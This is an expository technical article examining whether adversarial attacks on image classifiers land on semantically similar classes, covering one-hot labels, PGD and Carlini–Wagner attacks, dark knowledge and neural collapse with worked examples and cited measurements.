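# Do adversarial attacks treat similar classes as simply different? Class similarity and the robustness of image classifiers

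## Classifiers, class labels and attacks that search for errors

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most are neural networks trained on a large collection of labelled pictures. A network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail in a way that people do not. Someone who knows its internals can make it classify a photograph of a cat as a truck by changing the pixels so slightly that nobody would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an adversarial attack.

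It is odd that a slight change to a picture of a cat can make a classifier label it a truck. One possible explanation is that the training labels mark "cat" as right and every other class as wrong, so nothing in training makes "truck" a worse mistake than "dog". If so, the network doesn't learn which classes are alike, and an attack can change its answer to any class. This explanation is intuitive, but it combines several claims that can be true or false separately. Distinguishing them requires some terminology.

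### From pixels to a loss

A colour picture $x$ enters the network as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Successive layers transform that list, and the layer before the last produces a vector of features, often several hundred numbers long. This vector is the representation, $h(x)$. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_i$ and an offset $b_i$ for each class $i$, and computes one raw score per class, the logit:

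$$z_i = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, that is, positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

Training needs a target to compare these with. The usual one is a one-hot label, a vector $t$ with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so (1, 0, 0) for a cat. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

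$$L = -\sum_i t_i \log p_i$$

Every term but one is zero, so the loss is $-\log p_{\text{cat}}$, or 0.33 in the example. Training repeats this over many thousands of pictures and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the loss. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) notes that one-hot labels "convey information about only one class". A soft label instead spreads part of the 1 over other classes. A classifier trained only on unaltered pictures is called a standard model.

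### Budgets, targets and costs

An attack needs a limit on the size of its change $\delta$, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of a truck. This limit is called the budget, written $\varepsilon$, and it is meaningful only together with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of $\delta$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three norms in common use. $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is Euclidean length, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. A common budget for small colour pictures is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, which lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception exactly.

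An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only when it gives one class $t$ that the attacker chose in advance. The smallest change that does the latter is the cost of class $t$ for that picture:

$$D_t(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the classifier gives } t \text{ for } x+\delta$$

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster, often less exact way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. A perfect untargeted attack would therefore always end in the wrong class that requires the smallest change to the image, and much of what follows depends on which class that is. Real attacks only approximate this. A smaller change than the one they find may exist, so the size they measure is an upper bound on the smallest change needed.

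The standard attack within a fixed budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the untargeted form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
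3. Move every value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget: any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original returns to the edge of the allowed range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $y$ for the correct class,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\right)$$

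On small colour pictures, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and used twenty steps for their hardest test. A targeted version of the attack replaces the correct class with the target and moves down the gradient instead of up. The untargeted version pushes the probability of the correct class down. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) says that two closely related attacks do this "without specifying which of the incorrect classes the model should select".

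The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) starts from the other end. Instead of fixing a budget and seeing what happens, it looks for the smallest change that reaches the target, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second compares the target's logit with the highest of the others, all computed on the altered picture. With $\kappa = 0$ it falls to zero once the target is ahead, and a larger $\kappa$ requires a wider lead. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that still succeeds. CW is therefore better suited to estimating $D_t$, and PGD to testing whether a model withstands a given $\varepsilon$. The two attacks can end in different classes on the same picture, because PGD can use the whole budget and need not stop at the nearest boundary.

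### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is an attack on the current network, with weights $\theta$, and the outer part is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and then updates the weights. The resulting model is robust, at least within the budget used in training.

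Training a classifier to resist attacks takes longer and tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022), one pass through the training pictures took about a minute normally and about ten with attacks. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures, while the same design reached 95.2% with standard training. How much of that loss is unavoidable remains an open question. For problems with two classes, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that a sufficiently flexible robust classifier lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible classifier, or of order $\varepsilon$ when the best classifier is regular enough.

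In its basic form adversarial training leaves the labels alone. An attacked cat still has the one-hot label for cat, so if one-hot labels were the root of the trouble, robust models would have it as well. (Many later versions do soften the labels, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) counts this as an advantage, though softening need not involve any similarity between classes.)

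### Datasets, and two ways for classes to be alike

Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small images in ten classes, six of them animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600 images each, grouped into 20 superclasses of five; maple, oak, palm, pine and willow make up "trees". ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes. Each is an entry in WordNet, a database of English that links words by meaning, so the classes can be grouped at any level of detail. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) counts 410 classes of organisms, including 130 canines (mostly dog breeds), 59 birds and 13 felines.

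These numbers matter for any claim about where attacks end up. If the wrong class came out purely at random, some errors would still look sensible by luck, and how many depends heavily on the dataset:

| Picture | Group | Wrong classes in the same group | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 cat | animals | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 truck | vehicles | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, any class | its superclass | 4 of 99 | 4% |
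| ImageNet dog | canines | 129 of 999 | 13% |
| ImageNet cat | felines | 12 of 999 | 1% |

A report that most attacked CIFAR-10 cat images are classified as other animals is therefore weak evidence, whereas a report that most attacked ImageNet cat images are classified as other felines would be strong evidence.

"Alike" also has two meanings here. Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of tables and chairs. Both are furniture, so a language-trained encoder should place their names close together, even though photographs of them are easy to tell apart. A common measure of semantic similarity is WordNet path similarity, the inverse of the shortest path between two words in the database. This measure is crude because, as *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision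 Models Using Language Models* (2025) points out, its values are discrete and often repeat, especially among distant classes.

Visual similarity is closeness in appearance. A mixing bowl is a utensil and eggnog is a drink, but photographs of eggnog nearly always show it in a bowl-like container. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) give this example in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. Visual similarity has no equivalent of WordNet, so they calculated it from the trained network itself, as the cosine of the angle between two classes' weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$. The values were very similar across four different networks. However, because this measure depends on what a network has learned, it can't be used as an independent test of whether the network learned the right thing.

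Visual and semantic similarity often go together, as with two breeds of hound. When they don't, a network may rely on visual similarity. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) reports that networks treat the toucan and the green mamba as similar, which is a mistake by WordNet's measure but understandable from the images. It suggests shared green markings and similar surroundings as the reason.

### The explanation in four steps

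With these terms in hand, the explanation reads as follows.

1. One-hot labels and the cross-entropy loss encode no similarity between classes.
2. So the trained representation encodes none: the class mean for cats (the average of $h(x)$ over all cat pictures) lies no closer to the one for dogs than to the one for trucks.
3. So every wrong class costs the same to reach: for a picture of a cat, $D_{\text{dog}}$ and $D_{\text{truck}}$ are about equal.
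4. So attacks end in wrong classes without regard to similarity, and similar classes turn up no more often than chance would have it.

A practical inference usually comes attached: if the labels carried similarity, the classifier would be more robust.

Each "so" marks an inference that could be wrong. The second step, for instance, does not follow from the first by logic alone, because the training data includes pictures as well as labels, and pictures of cats and dogs have features in common, such as fur, legs and living room backgrounds.

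Nobody seems to have defended all four steps in print, but the first has clear advocates. Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding*, observe that under the training loss, "tea-spoon" and "shark" are equally wrong for a picture of a spoon. Yu and Verma (2022), in *Improving Model Training via Self-learned Label Representations*, write that one-hot encoding "destroys any semantic relationships" between categories, with sandal, sneaker and shirt as their example. They aim for faster and more accurate training, however, and draw no conclusion about attacks.

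On the second step, Perotti and colleagues claim only that standard training does nothing to force the point clouds of similar classes close together. The clouds may still end up close. The stronger claim, that they do not, can be supported by neural collapse, a late stage of training in which all class means become equally far apart, though how close real networks get to it is a separate question. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) provides evidence against both claims by showing that cat and dog pictures lie close together in a standard model's representation.

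No one appears to defend the third step, and common practice conflicts with it. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest, which would have little point if all classes were equally hard to reach. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* goes further and assumes that similar targets are easier to reach than dissimilar ones.

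*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) comes closest to the fourth step when it says that traditional adversarial examples flip the label "disregarding the semantics of the labels". This may describe only how the attacks work. An attack whose objective ignores the meaning of labels can still land on a similar class nearly every time if similar classes are nearest. The same paper designs an attack that cannot pick a label from the original's own group, which would hardly be worth doing if ordinary attacks rarely picked one. In 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* had already noted that untargeted attacks on ImageNet could produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

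Perotti and colleagues suggest adversarial robustness as a further use for their similarity-based labels, but they do not attack their models. Their experiments measure accuracy, the severity of mistakes, the layout of the representation and the explanations the models yield. Two other groups connect labels with robustness, but for reasons unrelated to similarity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, credit the high dimension and entropy of their new labels. Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, come closest to the popular story when they state that one-hot encoding "directly contributes" to vulnerability. They object to it because it makes the gradients of separately trained networks alike, so that an attack built on one works on another. They replace one-hot labels with random vectors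 at right angles to each other, which keep all pairs of classes equally far apart, as one-hot labels do.

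## What the training loss and the attack objective say about similar classes

One-hot labels and the cross-entropy loss encode no similarity between classes. This is easy to prove for a single picture. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, in that order, the labels for cat and dog differ by (1, −1, 0), and the labels for cat and truck differ by (1, 0, −1). Both differences have length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, and so does the difference between any two one-hot labels, however many classes there are.

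The loss doesn't add any similarity either. For a cat picture it is $-\log p_{\text{cat}}$, so a classifier that gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives cat 0.6 and truck 0.4 also has a loss of 0.51. The correction that follows is just as even. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

which means that training pushes the dog logit down with strength 0.4 in the first case and the truck logit down with strength 0.4 in the second. More generally, renaming the classes changes nothing. If $\pi$ reorders the classes in the same way for the logits and the label, then $L(\pi z, \pi t) = L(z, t)$. Nobody could work out from the labels and the loss formula alone which classes are the animals.

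Many one-hot labels together can, however, convey that cats resemble dogs, even though no single label does. Suppose a dataset holds many similar blurry pictures, and annotators label 70% of them cat and 30% dog. The average loss on these pictures is lowest when the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits Menon and colleagues with the general observation that the expected loss depends on the true class probabilities. Classifiers probably learn little about similarity this way from the usual image datasets, where each picture has one label and most pictures are clear.

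### Why a symmetric loss can produce an asymmetric classifier

The first step is sound, but the second does not follow from it. The renaming argument shows only that after renaming the classes throughout the dataset, training can reach the same classifier with the new names attached. Dog and truck would be interchangeable for a cat picture only if swapping the dog pictures and the truck pictures also made no difference, but it does, because dogs look more like cats than trucks do.

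A toy example shows the mechanism. Let a picture consist of four features, fur, whiskers, snout and wheels, each either present (1) or absent (0). The cat has fur and whiskers, the dog has fur and a snout, and the truck has wheels. There is one picture of each, and the model is a single layer whose weights start at zero, so that every class begins with probability 1/3. One training step of size 1 on the three pictures gives class $i$ the weights

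$$w_i = \sum_n \left(t_i^{(n)} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) x^{(n)}$$

where $n$ runs over the pictures. The cat picture shares two features with itself, one with the dog and none with the truck, so its new logits are

$$z_{\text{cat}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = 1, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = 0, \qquad z_{\text{truck}} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = -1$$

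Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for truck. The labels were symmetric, but the model still ranks dog above truck because it learned from the dog picture to associate fur with "dog", and the cat has fur too. Without the fur feature, dog and truck would tie at −1/3 before softmax.

A deep network has to find its own features, but the same pressure applies, since a detector for fur is useful for every furry class. Yu and Verma criticize one-hot labels, but their method relies on the network picking up such similarities from the images. It replaces each one-hot label with the average of the network's own outputs for that class, because they argue that the relationships should be "inherent in data belonging to the classes". They report that the resulting labels reveal sensible hierarchies. This is not a clean test of one-hot training, because their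 image networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and were then trained on the new labels.

Under some conditions the symmetric solution really is the best one. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, replaced the network with an idealised function that can give any picture any logits, provided that the vector of logits is no longer than $R$. (Some limit is necessary, because scaling up the logits of a correct classifier always lowers the loss further.) The pictures then have no effect on one another, and one can minimise the loss picture by picture. With $k$ classes, the best logits are

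$$z_{\text{correct}} = R\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}}, \qquad z_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{R}{\sqrt{k(k-1)}}$$

For ten classes, that is about $0.95R$ for the correct class and $-0.11R$ for each of the others, so dog and truck get the same score on every cat picture. E and Wojtowytsch proved that, under similar limits on the representation and the last layer, the representation also becomes symmetric, with each class at a single point and all the points equally far apart. This is called neural collapse, and the proof is the best theoretical support for the second step.

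The proof assumes that a model can set its output for each picture independently. Where it can't, E and Wojtowytsch expect trade-offs between pictures. One of their counterexamples has three points on a line, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in another. A shallow network can't choose its outputs at the three points independently, and training does not in general bring the two outer points to the same output. They also wonder whether the tidy arrangement is desirable, or merely the optimum for a set of functions too large to guarantee good results on new pictures. Theory therefore allows both outcomes, and measurements on trained networks are needed to find out which one occurs.

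### Dark knowledge

A classifier can learn which classes are similar without similarity appearing in its labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean already illustrated this in *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides, with a picture of a dog. An ensemble (several networks whose outputs are averaged) gives dog 0.9, cat 0.1, cow one in a million and car one in a billion. The one-hot label gives cat, cow and car the same 0, yet the ensemble rates cow a thousand times as likely as car. They call this information dark knowledge and remark that a large network learns a similarity metric "even though this isn't the objective function for learning".

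*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the wrong-class probabilities as a side-effect of training on the correct answer. A classifier may rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. These probabilities also vary between images of the same class. For one handwritten 2, a network may put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, and for another 2 the reverse.

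Numbers this small have almost no effect on a loss, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them by dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. At $T = 4$, logits of 4, 3 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give probabilities of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17, compared with 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 from an ordinary softmax. They then train a second, usually smaller network on these softened probabilities, which is called distillation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs, it made 74.

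A more relevant experiment left out every picture of a 3 during distillation. Although the small network had never seen a 3 in training, it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after a correction to a single number, the offset for class 3. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits, so those probabilities must have contained information about what a 3 looks like.

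Hinton and colleagues also grouped the classes of a Google dataset with 15,000 labels, based only on which classes a trained network tended to predict together. One group contained Toyota, Opel and Mazda car models. Another contained several kinds of bridges, a viaduct and chimneys, which suggests that the groups follow appearance at least as much as meaning.

Better scores after distillation are weaker evidence, because soft targets also help for other reasons. Fang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to regularisation, which keeps the second network from becoming overconfident. Hinton and colleagues warn that the training loss leaves very negative logits almost unconstrained, so these could be very noisy. On a cat picture, the gap between the dog and truck logits is likely to be meaningful, but the gap between truck and ship may be noise.

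That lack of constraint matters, because it makes one-hot labels less of an obstacle to similarity than they appear. One can rewrite the loss as

$$L = \log\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. A low loss requires a small sum, however the wrong classes divide it among themselves. Uniform label smoothing, a common variation, is much stricter. It takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly, so that with ten classes the target might be 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when every wrong logit lies exactly 4.5 below the correct one, dog and truck alike.

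Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing erases much of the dark knowledge. On MNIST, a network trained with one-hot labels had an error of 0.67%, and a small network that learned from it reached 0.74%. A network trained with smoothed labels had a lower error, 0.59%, but the small network that learned from it reached only 0.91%. (The first network also used dropout, so the labels were not the only difference.) They saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where learning from a smoothed network was no better than training the small network directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes worse. Smoothed labels, rather than one-hot labels, therefore push all wrong classes towards equality.

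Soon afterwards, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed using dark knowledge to defend against attacks, by training on such probabilities.

### The direction an attack takes

An untargeted attack changes the pixels so that the loss for the correct class rises. Since $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, its gradient with respect to the pixels is

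$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla z_y + \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j = (p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla z_j$$

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, give the right-hand form. The probabilities add up to 1, so $1 - p_y$ is the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and the expression becomes

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\left(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y\right)$$

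Each bracket is the direction in pixel space that raises the score of class $j$ fastest relative to that of the correct class. The attack adds these directions, weighting each by the current probability of its class. If the model gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck, the dog direction has nine times the weight of the truck direction.

The attack depends on the sizes of the brackets as well as on their nine-to-one weights. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value goes up or down according to the sign of the weighted sum. Suppose raising a pixel value increases the bracket for dog by 1 unit and decreases the one for truck by 5. The sum is 0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.04, so the value goes up. If the decrease for truck is 10 units instead, the sum is 0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = −0.01, and the value goes down. A class with a small probability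 can therefore still determine which way a pixel changes if its logit is very sensitive to that pixel.

The weights also change as the attack proceeds. The ratio between two of them is $e^{z_j - z_k}$, so if the first few steps raise the dog logit by 1 and leave the truck logit unchanged, the ratio rises from 9 to about 24, and this early lead tends to grow. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) makes the related point that untargeted attacks may neglect information from low-probability classes, and adds targeted attacks to recover it.

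However, the lead depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by 10 keeps the classes in the same order, so the classifier's answers stay the same, but it shrinks a ratio of 9 to 1.25. Croce and Hein studied the opposite extreme, where the correct class has a probability very close to 1. All the weights are then nearly zero, and rounding can make the gradient exactly zero. This is why PGD had little success against one published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the defence's logits by a constant made the attack far more effective.

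### Other objectives

Croce and Hein compare this objective with an untargeted loss derived from Carlini and Wagner's work, usually called the CW loss:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = -z_y + \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

Its gradient is $\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y$, where $k$ is the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. On the same cat picture, dog has a weight of 1 and truck has a weight of 0, unless truck's logit overtakes dog's during the attack. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) contrasts this with running a separate attack on the difference $z_t - z_y$ for each wrong class $t$, so that every wrong class is tried, even if its logit starts lower than others.

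A targeted attack lowers the loss for its chosen class $t$ and so moves in the direction

$$-\nabla_x L(x, t) = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\left(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j\right)$$

The target now appears in every bracket, with a total weight of $1 - p_t$. If the target is truck, that weight is 0.99, compared with 0.01 in the untargeted attack. A low starting probability no longer reduces the pull towards a class, though the attack may still have further to go. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* used this to get more interesting errors. Its attack uses the network's dark knowledge to choose a target, the class with the lowest predicted probability. For a well-trained classifier, that class is usually very unlike the correct one, as airplane is unlike dog.

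For comparison, an objective with similarity built in would look different. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, wanted attacks that leave the whole superclass, since standard ones, they found, tend to stay among similar classes. One of their losses is $-\log \sum_{i \in S} p_i$, where $S$ contains the correct class and its relatives. If cat and dog form one superclass, raising dog at the expense of cat gains the attack nothing. The following weights on each logit's gradient apply to the same cat picture (a negative weight pushes the class down):

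| Objective | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Untargeted CW loss | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, target truck | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |
| Superclass loss, cat and dog together | −0.009 | −0.001 | +0.010 |

Only the last objective contains information about which classes belong together, and Kumano and colleagues had to supply it. In the two untargeted rows above it, the bias toward dog comes entirely from the model's probabilities or logit ranking and from its gradients $\nabla z_j$. If the model gave dog and truck a probability of 0.05 each and its logits for both were equally sensitive to the pixels, the cross-entropy attack would initially favor neither.

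## Whether trained classifiers place similar classes close together

Measurements show that ordinary trained networks place related classes closer together than unrelated ones, and that this grouping appears within the first few passes through the training images. This contradicts the second step of the explanation, which says that a trained network places cats no closer to dogs than to trucks. The best evidence for that step comes from networks trained long past the point where they classified every training image correctly, but on ImageNet even those networks keep some of the grouping.

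### Feature distance and WordNet distance

The most direct measurement comes from Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*. They trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet and compared two tables of distances between its classes. The first table holds the shortest path between each pair of classes in WordNet. The second comes from the network:

1. Take a sample of training images from every class and split each sample into a query half and a support half.
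2. Compress the features of these images to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. For each query image of class $i$, find the distance to the nearest support image of class $j$.
4. Compute $P_r(i,j)$, the share of query images that have such a neighbour within a radius $r$, and average it over all radii up to a maximum:

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{1}{r_{\max}} \int_0^{r_{\max}} P_r(i,j)\, dr$$

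The overlap $\rho$ is close to 1 if the images of class $i$ lie among those of class $j$, and the distance between the classes is $1 - \rho$. Malashin and colleagues also tried a simpler distance, the one between class means after the same compression. These are the correlations with WordNet distance at different depths of the network:

| Layer | Overlap of images | Distance between class means |
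|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Second block | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Third block | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Representation | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Logits | 0.60 | 0.62 |

If the second step were true, the last two rows would be near zero. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about 36% of the variation in distances, but some of the remainder is probably due to WordNet's limits as a measure of similarity. For example, a network that places toucans near green mambas gets a lower correlation because WordNet places them far apart. UMAP's compression is a bigger problem because it stretches some distances and shrinks others. These figures therefore show that related classes tend to be neighbours, but not how much closer they are in the original representation.

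The correlation rises steeply in the first five epochs (full passes through the training images), peaks at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then starts to fall.

The network also learns to give answers in the right broad category before it learns finer distinctions. Malashin and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group. For comparison, they did the same with three random groups of the same sizes. The ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy on the real groups after 6 epochs and on the random groups after 64. When they split the animals alone into 18 groups, reaching that level took 48 epochs for the real groups and 114 for random ones. Two smaller convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, also learned the broad groups first.

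The final accuracies also give evidence about similarity. The ResNet-50 predicted the exact class for 79% of new images, the right real group for 97.7% and the right random group for 87.6%. So when it got the class wrong, its prediction was still in the right real group about 89% of the time, compared with 41% for the random groups.

Malashin and colleagues tested two simple reasons for this order and rejected both. Lower layers, which settle earlier in training, were worse than the top layer at recognising broad categories, and the network depended on fine image detail at least as much early in training as late. The researchers favour the explanation that related classes share features, so the detectors for those features get more training. Fur was such a feature in the toy example with the cat, the dog and the truck.

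### Similarity in the weights

The last layer's weight vectors $w_i$ can also show whether a classifier places similar classes close together, and comparing them requires no images. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) tracked the cosine between every pair of weight vectors while six networks trained on a smaller version of ImageNet. After five epochs, a ResNet-18 already had two large blocks of similar classes, animals and artifacts. These blocks were still faint in SwinV2, a transformer, but by epoch 200 the two networks' similarity patterns looked almost the same.

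Agreement with WordNet grew mostly in the first 25 epochs, although accuracy kept improving for another 25 to 75. After that, agreement fell slightly. Filus and Żarski found that the most similar classes first moved closer together and later moved apart, and they suggest that this separation reduces confusion between them. This makes sense because once a network can tell dogs from teapots, most of its remaining loss comes from pairs such as two breeds of terrier.

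The weights can also be used to build a tree of classes. Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *HCL-FF*, trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen CIFAR-10 network, scaled each class's weight vector to length 1 and repeatedly merged the closest vectors. They found the resulting tree sensible enough to use as a source of superclasses for further training. This is weaker evidence than the other two results because they trained each layer of the network separately, which is unusual.

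### Neural collapse

The late decline that both Malashin and Filus report raises the possibility that similarity would disappear altogether if training went on long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a trend of exactly this kind. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets, for 300 or 350 epochs, which took most of them far beyond the point where they made no more errors on the training images. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean of class $i$, $\mu_G$ the average of all class means, and $C$ the number of classes. As training continued, four things happened together:

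1. The variation within each class shrank towards zero, so that every training image of a cat ended up near $\mu_{\text{cat}}$.
2. The centred class means $\mu_i - \mu_G$ approached equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approached $-1/(C-1)$.
3. The weight vectors $w_i$ lined up with the centred class means, apart from their scale.
4. The classifier's answer came to be whichever class had the nearest mean.

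The value $-1/(C-1)$ follows from the symmetry. Centred class means add up to zero. If they all have the same length, one can rescale them to unit vectors $u_i$, and if every pair has the same cosine $c$, then

$$0 = \left\|\sum_i u_i\right\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With ten classes, the cosine between each pair is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees. With 1,000 classes, it is −0.001, or just over 90 degrees. No other arrangement places every pair further apart.

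Under complete collapse, classes would be "simply different" in the strict sense, with every pair of class means equally far apart. If the centred means have length $r$, that distance is $r\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$ for $C$ classes. With ten classes, the cat mean is $1.49r$ from both the dog mean and the truck mean. Because the weights line up with the means, and if we ignore offsets, a collapsed cat picture also gets the same logit for dog as for truck. Papyan and colleagues conclude that a collapsed network is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another. They also found that their networks became more robust to attacks during this phase, which counts against blaming adversarial examples on a lack of class similarity.

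Theory supports the trend, but mostly through models that ignore the input images. Kothapalli (2022) explains in the review *Neural Collapse* that the most popular model treats each image's features as free variables, independent of the image. The proof by E and Wojtowytsch relies on the same kind of assumption. Such models therefore can't account for visual similarity between classes such as cats and dogs.

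### How far real networks collapse

Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet using the recipe of Papyan and colleagues, who had used a smaller network. At the end of training, a UMAP plot of the network's representation showed a tight cluster for each class but didn't show which classes were related. They conclude that late training removes the class hierarchy from the last layer's features. However, when they plotted only the class means, the hierarchy had faded but was still visible at the final epoch. They attribute this to averaging, which reduces noise, and expect a larger network to collapse fully if it trains for longer.

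The class means matter more here, since equal spacing is a claim about them. If the means still have neighbours that match WordNet, the collapse is incomplete. But UMAP adjusts for local distances, so it can make a very small tendency for related classes to be neighbours look like a clear one.

The recipe also differs from the usual way of training image classifiers because it uses no data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops). The ResNet-152 classified only 65% of new images correctly, compared with 79% for the smaller ResNet-50 that Malashin and colleagues trained with augmentation. When they added only horizontal flips, the ResNet-152 no longer reached 100% accuracy on its training images, and they saw no collapse.

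Perotti and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with plain cross-entropy and computed the cosine similarity between the representations of every pair of test images. A plot ordered by superclass showed high similarity within each class but no blocks of related classes. Networks trained on labels that included the class hierarchy did show such blocks. This comparison seems at first to support the second step for a network trained without any special recipe.

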